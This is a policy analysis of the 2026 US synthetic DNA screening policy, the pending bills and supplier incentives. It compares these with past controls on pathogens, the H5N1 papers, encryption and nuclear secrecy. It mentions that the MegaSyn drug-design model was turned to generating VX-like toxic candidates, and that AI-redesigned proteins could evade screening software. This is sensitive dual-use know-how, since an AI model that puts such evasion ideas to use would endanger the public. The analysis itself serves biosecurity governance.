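The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in the president's order. It will take full effect in October 2027, after a 340-day phase-in.

The main difference from the 2024 framework is that someone other than the supplier will check the screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains to research institutions how this will work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and verify "Screeners", the services that check sequences. HHS and the agriculture department will keep a public list of "Adherent Suppliers". Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from that list, as will subrecipients, such as a second university that carries out part of a grant.

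To get on the list, suppliers must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener, check who their customers are, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A manufacturer, a reseller and an outside vendor can meet these requirements jointly, so a small company doesn't have to build its own screening system.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers by sending them realistic test cases to see what they miss. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve.

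With direct reporting, the authorities no longer depend on a supplier's willingness to report its own customer. It could also produce many reports about ordinary virologists, since most people who order viral genes have legitimate reasons. NIST has yet to standardise the reporting procedures, and the effects will depend largely on how serious a match must be before a screener reports it.

The policy is stricter on benchtop machines than the 2024 framework, which covered their sale. From October 2027, any new machine a grantee buys must block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. In effect, each job needs outside approval, as each request to a hosted AI model does.

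A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A false certification can also lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, as it can under the July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research. A university will therefore want its purchasing office to block orders from unlisted suppliers, because one postdoctoral researcher's small credit card purchase of a gene could put the whole university's grants at risk.

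Researchers had asked for outside checks well before this. In June 2025, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) recommended that, from 1 January 2026, grantees buy only from suppliers that had passed a third-party assessment. The government has adopted much the same idea, but it will take full effect about 21 months after the proposed date.

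Biosecurity specialists generally welcomed the policy. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, according to a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). But he doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST is late in verifying screeners, suppliers cannot qualify, and the government will have to delay the purchasing rule or leave grantees with few places to buy DNA.

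### Who is still outside the rule

NSTM-6 binds people who take federal research money, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier that will serve them. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no details or enforcement mechanism for this.

The university with the mutation table must therefore buy its viral gene from a listed supplier. The company that runs the same experiment with its investors' money doesn't have to, though it may well do so anyway, since the largest suppliers already screen. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will lead suppliers to screen all their customers. He also finds some of its key terms vague and expects it to add a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers.

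The rule on benchtop synthesisers also excludes machines that laboratories already own, as Gronvall pointed out to *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them. She added that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and screening does not cover those methods.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, set two targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second target refers only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). The share of dangerous orders caught would probably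 be higher, because large suppliers are more likely to screen. The industry has presumably not reached these targets yet.

Monrad and colleagues also want governments to avoid revealing which suppliers are lax. A public list of approved suppliers would make this difficult, but purchasing officers would struggle to follow the rule without one. A law covering every supplier would remove most of the difficulty.

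### Why suppliers ask to be regulated

Gammack admits that companies seldom ask for regulation, but several large DNA suppliers have done so. He calls the consortium's screening protocol useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes requires a supplier to turn a customer away, so a competitor that doesn't screen may win the sale.

This example uses invented prices to show how the problem gets worse as DNA gets cheaper. Suppose two suppliers each spend $60 on making a gene and want a profit of $6, but only one screens its orders. Its screening software costs $1 per order, and one order in 50 is flagged and needs two hours of a specialist's time at $75 an hour. That is $150 per flagged order, or $3 averaged over all 50, so screening adds $4 to the average cost of an order.

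| | Gene costs $60 to make | Gene costs $15 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Price from the supplier that screens | $70 | $25 |
| Price from the supplier that doesn't | $66 | $21 |
| Discount for buying without screening | 5.7% | 16% |

Gronvall described the same trend in her WNYC interview, saying that the cost of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. A laboratory might not change supplier to save 5.7%, particularly if its current one delivers reliably, but a company that orders thousands of genes a year would certainly notice a 16% saving.

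NSTM-6 changes this calculation for some suppliers. Suppose a supplier fills 10,000 orders a year and charges $70 for each, whether it screens or not. It makes $6 per order if it screens everyone, or $60,000 in total. If it screens nobody, it makes $10 per order but loses every customer with a federal grant. When those customers account for a share f of its orders, its profit without screening is

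$10 × 10,000 × (1 − f).

This equals $60,000 when f is 40%. Screening is therefore more profitable than not screening for a supplier that sells mostly to universities, but not for one that sells mostly to private companies. A supplier with both kinds of customer would make the most by screening only the orders that the policy covers, if separating the two groups costs little. NTI notes that nothing requires such a supplier to screen the rest.

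A law that covered every sale would add the same $4 to both suppliers' costs, so neither could gain by skipping screening. Responsible suppliers would prefer such a law to a pledge because they would no longer lose orders by screening. The preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market.

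### The June letter and the bills

Support for a law extends beyond the suppliers. On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). ChinaTalk reported that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who head OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind respectively, signed it. The letter asked the United States to require companies to screen DNA and RNA orders before filling them.

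The AI executives who asked Congress to regulate DNA suppliers have an obvious interest in this solution because, according to ChinaTalk, the cost of screening falls mainly on the suppliers and hardly affects AI development. That is no reason to reject the proposal, which the suppliers also support, but the executives' signatures are little evidence of what rules they would accept for biological models.

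Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar is working on it with him. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. The government would have to review its existing biosecurity powers, plan how to fill the gaps, and start carrying out the plan as far as current law allows.

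The bill would set penalties of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation, and its regulations would replace voluntary federal guidelines. Fleetwood quotes both provisions in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a newsletter article that presents the bill as a government takeover of vital research material.

| | Federal guidance (2010, 2023) | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 (2026) | S. 3741 (proposed) |
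|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty? | Nobody | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Suppliers |
| What is the duty? | None; suppliers may screen | Buy from suppliers that say they comply | Buy from listed suppliers | Screen orders and customers |
| Who checks the screening? | The supplier | The supplier | NIST | The Commerce Department, with a testing centre at NIST |
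| What follows a breach? | Possible damage to reputation | The funder's usual remedies | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion and possible fraud claims | A civil penalty of up to $750,000 |

The bill's largest penalty is much smaller than the $400 million the hypothetical university could lose through five years' exclusion under NSTM-6. But the bill's penalty would fall on the supplier, which does the screening and can correct it, and would also reach suppliers with no federally funded customers. A moderate fine that a regulator is willing to impose may work better than an enormous penalty that would also shut down a university's cancer research.

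NTI names H.R. 10197 as the corresponding House bill. ChinaTalk describes a House bill from August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, as narrower than the Senate's. This is probably H.R. 10197. Neither the House nor the Senate bill had become law by 12 November 2026. Bills that haven't been enacted lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

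NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and Congress to pass the result early in the new term. Its version would apply to every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer has federal money. The Commerce Department would have one year to write binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would have clear authority to test screeners. NSTM-6, by comparison, calls for a review at least every four years, and a future president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

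California has considered its own law, Assembly Bill 1864, which was still a proposal when Gammack wrote. He describes it as seeking requirements similar to the Senate bill's for suppliers within the state. He gives California credit for acting but prefers a federal law, because customers could easily avoid one state's rules by ordering from another. Different rules in several states would also be harder for suppliers to follow. Gammack has a commercial reason to prefer one set of rules, but he is right that customers could easily order from another state, because DNA can be shipped across state lines overnight.

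### Screening outside the United States

Gronvall notes that NSTM-6 applies only in the United States. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis suppliers are in China and warns that customers could send orders to countries with looser rules. It proposes adding screening to the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. Both governments have reasons to want screening, neither would have to slow its AI companies, and each could verify it more easily than a promise about model training.

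Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, puts more hope in trade. American scientists buy a lot of DNA, so a foreign supplier that wants their business would have to meet American standards. If it then applied the same process to all its customers, the American rule would in effect cover its customers in other countries without a treaty. This could work for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only in its home market would have no reason to change.

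Hopkins compares the American effort with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening duties as part of a Biotech Act. As a regulation, the Act would apply to companies throughout the EU regardless of who funds their customers, much as S. 3741 would in the United States. Hopkins recommends that American rules follow international (ISO) standards, which would let a supplier use largely the same system in several countries.

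### Cost, capture and lists that go out of date

Screening rules are harder on small suppliers. Suppose that software, records and certification cost $200,000 a year, however many orders a supplier fills. That is $2 per order for a supplier with 100,000 orders a year, but $50 per order for one with 4,000, nearly as much as making the gene in the example above. Some small firms would close or sell to larger ones, leaving customers with less choice.

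Shared services would reduce this cost by letting small suppliers pay for screening by the order. NSTM-6 already lets suppliers use outside screeners, and Hopkins wants the government to help the American third-party screening industry grow. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* suggests that India could offer ongoing compliance work as an affordable service to laboratories at home and across the Global South.

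Large suppliers might also shape the rules to suit themselves, which is one form of what Hopkins calls regulatory capture. Their experts know the most about screening, so they will advise the officials who write the standard. If that standard describes how one company's software works, a competitor with a cheaper or better method could fail to qualify. NIST can limit this risk by testing what a screener catches without prescribing a method. The 2024 framework already allowed commercial, open-source and in-house software. Publishing test results would also help, but NIST would have to withhold the test sequences and details of each screener's failures because they would help people avoid detection.

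A list of known threats also needs constant updating. AI can design sequences that less closely resemble known ones, which can make matching against the list less reliable. Testing standards are meant to reveal such weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and to require every verified screener to fix them. In October 2025, researchers reported a flaw of this kind in screening software, which they had found in computer-based tests using redesigned proteins. They did not show that these proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared.

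That case shows that voluntary cooperation can work quickly when a few companies produce the software and researchers warn them first, but it doesn't show that every supplier installed the fix. The Hindustan Times article argues that passing a test today does not guarantee safety a year from now, and that someone has to pay for updates and make sure suppliers use them. A certificate that expires unless the screener passes new tests would deal with this better than a one-time approval.

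The stricter standard due in October 2026 was meant to make screening depend less on resemblance. Ram describes it as a shift towards catching sequences because of what they do. Function is a better definition of danger than resemblance, but it is harder to apply. Software can measure how closely two sequences match, but the function of a new sequence may be uncertain until somebody tests it in a laboratory. Suppliers therefore need a standard that specifies which predictions to rely on, and they were still waiting for that guidance in early October.

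Under S. 3741, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which sequences to list after consulting other agencies, companies and academics. Fleetwood objects that officials could expand the list and gain control over material that vaccine developers need. Congress could partly address this objection by giving customers a quick appeal and requiring reasons for each addition. But if the regulator needed Congress's permission to add each new threat, the list would lag years behind the threats it is meant to cover.

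Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one. Screening is cheap by comparison, and mainly needs a modest budget for NIST from government.

### What carries over to models and data

A company or university that hosts a biological AI model is the closest equivalent of a DNA supplier, since it too can check its users and refuse requests. The US government could have NIST test such hosts and publish a list of those that pass. It could then require grant recipients to deposit high-risk models and datasets only with a listed host, just as NSTM-6 requires them to buy DNA from a listed supplier. Academic groups would not each have to develop expertise in checking users. The shared platforms that Carter and Butchello proposed for managed access would be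 natural candidates for the list.

A single screener that works for many DNA suppliers can maintain better software than most of them could alone, and it has less reason to approve a doubtful order for the sake of a sale. An independent service could similarly check applications to use several hosted AI models. It would have to protect users' unpublished ideas, which a sequence or a query can easily reveal.

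A DNA supplier can check every new order, including repeat orders from the same customer, whereas an AI developer has no later order to refuse once someone has downloaded a model's weights. Laboratories can copy DNA too, but unlike copying a file, this takes equipment and biological skill, and they have to send the copy physically.

Under the benchtop rule, a new synthesiser can contact a screener before each job because its manufacturer controls the design. A developer who hosts a model has similar control. Open weights are more like the machines that laboratories bought before the rule. Unlike those machines, however, downloaded weights don't wear out, need no chemicals or repairs, and can't be traded in.

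It is also easier to define what to look for in a DNA order than in an AI model. Screeners compare each order with a list that specialists have worked on for two decades. No such list exists for models, because the same weights can produce both a harmless enzyme and something worrying. Pathogen datasets fall somewhere in between, because a regulator could define them by the virus and the property that the laboratory measured, but their contribution to a future model is uncertain.

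Developers of biological AI models also have different commercial incentives from DNA suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders lose sales to competitors that don't, so they want a law that covers everyone. An academic group that posts its model online usually loses no sales to less careful groups, and it gains citations from being open. So while some DNA suppliers asked Congress for rules, AI developers may not, and most of the pressure would then have to come from funders, security officials and scientists worried about misuse.

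## What happened when other sensitive fields were regulated?

Unlike DNA suppliers, scientists in most other sensitive fields had no commercial reason to ask for a law, but governments regulated some of those fields anyway. American rules on dangerous pathogens have lasted almost thirty years, while the United States lifted most of its controls on encryption software in 2000.

### The select agent rules

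In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier. He had faxed a false letterhead that made his home look like a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious only when Harris called to complain about slow delivery, and police later found the unopened vials in his car. No law barred him from acquiring plague, so he was charged with wire fraud and pleaded guilty.

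*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the American rules on "select agents" to this case. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that proposed the first rules, so he is not a neutral observer. The first rules took effect in 1997, covered 42 agents and toxins, and required a laboratory to register only if it shipped or received one.

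The gap became obvious in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked CDC for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax. CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had only kept an old stock in the freezer never had to register.

Congress closed the gap with two laws, in 2001 and 2002. A laboratory must now register before it possesses a select agent. It must also name everyone who needs access and submit identifying details such as fingerprints. The Attorney General checks these people against a list of "restricted persons", which includes fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. Government inspectors can visit the laboratory. Anyone who knowingly holds a biological agent without a peaceful purpose faces up to ten years in prison. By the end of 2012, the programme covered more than 400 facilities and more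 than 13,000 approved people.

Background checks might not have stopped the anthrax letters, because the spores presumably came from a federal laboratory. The government later put the 13 most dangerous agents in a top tier. Laboratories that hold these agents must keep assessing staff after hiring them and put three physical barriers around the material.

The safety record since then looks good but is hard to interpret. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases and none of theft. Only one of 3,412 shipments was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed that package. But nobody collected such reports before the rules, so these numbers have no baseline. Critics also point out that anyone with some microbiological training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature.

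The rules also cover some genetic material. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, explains that they apply to synthetic DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but only to whole genomes. They therefore don't cover the mutation table. If the virus in the table is listed, the laboratory has to register its freezer and vet its staff, but it could still post the results online.

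### What the pathogen rules cost

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how the two laws affected research. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002 with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover. One of their measures was the number of research papers per million dollars of American research funding. The first two columns below give the figures as Morse reports them, and the third is calculated from them.

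| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The average cost of an anthrax paper rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. Some of this increase would have happened without the laws, since *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive. If the same trend applied to all three organisms, removing it leaves a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax (5.7 divided by 1.5, before rounding) and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola.

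Even those smaller figures probably overestimate the rules' effect. The anthrax letters led Congress both to pass the laws and to spend far more on biodefence, so comparing the years before and after 2002 cannot separate the effects of the two. New money takes time to produce papers, and some of it may have gone into animal studies in high-containment laboratories, which are expensive and yield few papers. Morse notes that the study did not account for the kind of research being done or the rising price of laboratory animals, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Comparison with a single control organism cannot correct for all these factors.

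Other effects were milder than critics had predicted. Dias and colleagues found more papers, more authors and larger research networks after 2002, though scientists also left the field more quickly than those who studied *Klebsiella*. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), there was no mass exodus, no small group of institutions came to control access, and the US Army collaborated more than before. Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola and declined only in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria, even though the rules should have affected that work least.

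Scientists complained mostly about time. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some said their work took twice as long and that they had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. They had to record the exact volume of a sample even when moving it between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that she had waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory, whereas new staff now waited six to nine months just to start training at the level below. The Army adds its own rules, so civilian laboratories may have had an easier time. Still, in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

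Registration depends on regulators being able to find what is registered. An inspector can count vials, and a laboratory that stops its work can destroy them or hand them over. Nobody could list everyone who has a copy of Evo 2, and a criminal penalty for possessing it would apply to students who had downloaded it for a class.

### Two governments and two bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. He submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team in the United States had done related work, submitted his to *Nature*.

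The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government but has no power over journals, asked both journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. They held the papers back for months, although no law required it. The plan was to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them, but officials never found a workable way to do that. In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

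The Dutch government instead used a European Union law that requires a licence to export sensitive technology. Officials decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal counted as an export. According to slides hosted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the American debate surprised the Dutch government, and an export licence seemed the only instrument available. Fouchier applied for one under protest. Had he published without it, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

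He got the licence in April 2012. Dutch News' *Controversial bird flu virus will be published in Science after all* (2012) reported that the paper would appear after some amendments. Both papers were in print by the end of June, so the voluntary request and the legal demand ended in much the same way.

Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the permit requirement in court, arguing that the EU rules exempt basic research. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government. Dutch News' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported the court's reasoning that publication without a permit would have broken European law on the spread of biological weapons. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* added that similar Dutch studies would also need a permit. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam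 annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, finding that the Haarlem court should never have heard the case because Erasmus had received its permit and had nothing left to sue over.

No Dutch court ruling still in force therefore decides whether the experiment was basic research, or whether a government may demand an export licence for a scientific paper. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed the licence requirement still applied. A scientist who objects would have to sue before applying for a licence, and might wait years to publish.

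Earlier safeguards had not prevented any of this. NIH had funded the work, the laboratory had upgraded its containment for it, and nobody accused Fouchier of breaking a rule. He had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen said the safeguards fell short because they dealt with safety inside the laboratory and hardly addressed publication. A code of conduct, he said, makes scientists think about the issues but does not tell them whether a particular experiment is acceptable. His academy wanted a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage. The government rejected the idea in 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise.

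Both governments could act because two journals had the papers and were willing to wait. A laboratory that posts its data or model online gives officials no time to intervene first. Export licensing is also poorly suited to the internet. Van der Bruggen thought that publishing in a Dutch journal might not formally require a licence, even though people all over the world could read the paper within minutes.

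### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, most serious work on cryptography, the science of codes, in the United States took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. University computer scientists then began to publish powerful methods. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the government responded.

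The US government first tried compulsion with cryptography, and it went badly. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reasons and did not tell him how to appeal. After public protests, it withdrew the order within months. An NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, had also warned a professional society that presenting papers at its conference might break the arms export law. The society held the conference anyway, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing.

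The National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the research, next tried attaching a condition to its funding. In 1980 the NSA told it that the results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, could seriously harm national security if published. The NSF funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed the result. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the wording and negotiated a different version.

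A nine-member group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and others, including the NSA's chief lawyer, then looked for a general solution. It considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a system in which taking part and complying would both be voluntary. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could ask for the opinion of a five-person committee, with three members chosen by the president's science adviser.

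By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. The agency and the authors resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Davida, a member of the group, had voted against the plan because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

Wallerstein explains the success by features that few other fields share. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, most of them knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject as well as they did. The earlier threats probably helped too, since authors knew what the government might try if they refused. The NSA still worried that a breakthrough paper would slip through, and that this would become more likely as the field grew.

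A voluntary review of biological AI models would involve more reading, but a well-staffed office could handle the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, especially if most need only a brief look. Finding an agency that biologists consider both competent and trustworthy would be harder, and most of the developers have never met each other.

### Encryption as a munition

The voluntary system covered research papers, while encryption products came under export law, which classed them as munitions. In the 1990s an American company could usually get permission to sell encryption software abroad only if the software used short keys, typically of 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days, and a thousand such computers need about 18 minutes. Each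 extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many as a 40-bit key.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him the program was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it, which in practice included posting it online. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. Its main objection was that officials could block publication in advance, with no firm deadline and no proper court review.

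The ruling never became settled precedent. The appeals court agreed to hear the case again with more judges, which cancelled the panel's decision, and the government changed its rules before the new hearing. From January 2000, companies could export most encryption products after a single technical review, and anyone could post source code publicly after notifying the government. A judge dismissed what was left of Bernstein's case in 2003, when officials said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against him.

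By then people had been getting around the controls for years. The controls treated a printed book differently from a disk containing the same code, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code, took the books abroad legally and scanned the pages back into working software. Foreign companies sold strong encryption to customers whom American companies had to turn away. Online shops and banks also needed strong encryption. Wallerstein had already warned in 1982 that too much secrecy could harm national security by leaving businesses open to fraud and sabotage.

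Programmers also left the weakened, export-grade encryption in many websites and browsers after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force those sites and browsers to fall back on it.

A biological AI model resembles encryption software in most practical respects. It is a file, people abroad can build their own, and many honest users want it. But a court could give model weights less legal protection than the program that trains them, because the judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers read and write source code, and nobody reads billions of weights to learn an idea. Even if that made a licensing rule lawful, people might still get around it. The encryption rules failed as much because people could get around them as because of the courts.

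### Secret from the moment of creation

United States law restricts nuclear information from the moment anyone creates it, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, and on their use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. People call this information "born secret". On its face, the restriction binds even a private citizen who has never had a clearance or a grant and who works everything out from library books. The Act provides prison sentences for disclosure in some circumstances and lets the government ask a court to stop publication.

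In March 1979, the government used that power against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had no access to classified documents. He had pieced the account together from published material, tours of weapons factories and interviews, and wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling public debate. A federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked the article. He accepted that this was a serious restriction on the press, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could have worse consequences, including nuclear war.

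Events outside the courtroom then undermined the case. A researcher found official reports with similar information on the open shelves of a government library. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, wrote his own version of the information in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed it in September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No appeals court decided whether Congress may make a private person's own conclusions secret. The Act is still in force, but how far it applies to people outside the government remains uncertain.

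This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, since any one of several people could work out the secret and only one newspaper had to be willing to print it. By suing, the government had also revealed that Morland was roughly right. Because much of the evidence was secret, even the magazine's editors could not see the full case against them.

Nuclear weapons have nevertheless spread much more slowly than the information about them. A country that understands the design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large, expensive and fairly conspicuous plants to make, and international inspectors track much of this material. Leaks of Restricted Data were tolerable because secrecy was never the only barrier. Synthesis screening plays a similar role in biology, but it is a weaker barrier because producing a virus doesn't require an enrichment plant, and a laboratory that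 has grown a small amount can grow more.

The Act was also easier to put into effect because government laboratories and their contractors produced nearly all the early weapons data, and access to the secrets and the people who knew them was already restricted. Pathogen data comes from universities, hospitals and companies in dozens of countries. A born-secret rule for biology would have to apply to laboratories that have always published their results, and would cover scientists who did not know they had created anything secret.

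### The toxic molecule test

The chemistry case is the only one of these that began with an AI model. In 2021 the organisers of an arms control conference invited a speaker from a small drug-discovery company. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of the conference series, says that such invitations often prompt speakers to think about how others could misuse their work. The company tested its own model, MegaSyn, by making it seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Lu and Lewis use this test as their case study.

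The model produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The team published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the details that would help someone repeat it.

Nobody has made or tested the molecules, which Lu and Lewis describe as more toxic than most known agents. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, rightly notes that the test showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool, but not whether the particular molecules would work. The reappearance of VX suggests that the predictions had some merit. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Margaret Kosal, who studies weapons and emerging technology, says that turning a predicted structure into a real chemical takes expertise, equipment and materials, and is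 harder for a new chemical than for a known one because nobody has yet studied its properties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention barely addresses software. The treaty bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, which it defines to include toxic chemicals, the ingredients used to make them, and the munitions and devices that release them. It also lists particular chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. According to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*, these lists have proved too rigid, because chemists can design around them, as the developers of the Novichok nerve agents did. The treaty also defines chemical weapons by purpose, so a toxic chemical made for hostile use counts as one even if it appears on no list.

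A person who used MegaSyn to develop a weapon would therefore violate the treaty, but owning or publishing the program would not in itself violate it. National rules mostly have the same focus. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that long-standing restrictions apply to making or possessing certain compounds and their ingredients.

A rule that applies only once someone makes the substance is defensible in chemistry. A poison does not reproduce, so an attacker has to make as much as he intends to use, and buying large amounts of the ingredients may attract attention. With a contagious virus, a tiny amount could be enough, so the same rule leaves much less room for error in biology, and design tools matter more.

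### Copies, holders and agreement about harm

The cases differ in how easily people could copy the material, how many people had it, and whether those affected agreed that it was dangerous.

| | Could someone copy it? | Who had it? | Did people agree on the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Only by growing it in a laboratory | More than 400 registered facilities in 2012 | Largely, though not on which agents to list |
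| H5N1 papers | Yes, once published | Two research teams, their journals and officials | No |
| Encryption | Yes, almost instantly | A few dozen researchers in 1982, and the general public by 2000 | No |
| Nuclear weapons | The information yes, the material no | Mostly government laboratories and contractors | Yes about the weapons, no about Morland's article |
| Toxic molecules | The file yes, the chemical only by making it | One company | Yes about nerve agents, but the new molecules are untested |
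| Biological AI models | Yes, almost instantly | Developers in 76 countries, and anyone who downloads open weights | No |

The most durable controls apply to physical things, such as pathogens, plutonium and chemical ingredients. Making more of them takes skill or equipment, and someone can find, count and remove them. Controls on information alone did worse, except for the cryptographers' voluntary review, which worked as long as a few people produced all the information and had some reason to cooperate.

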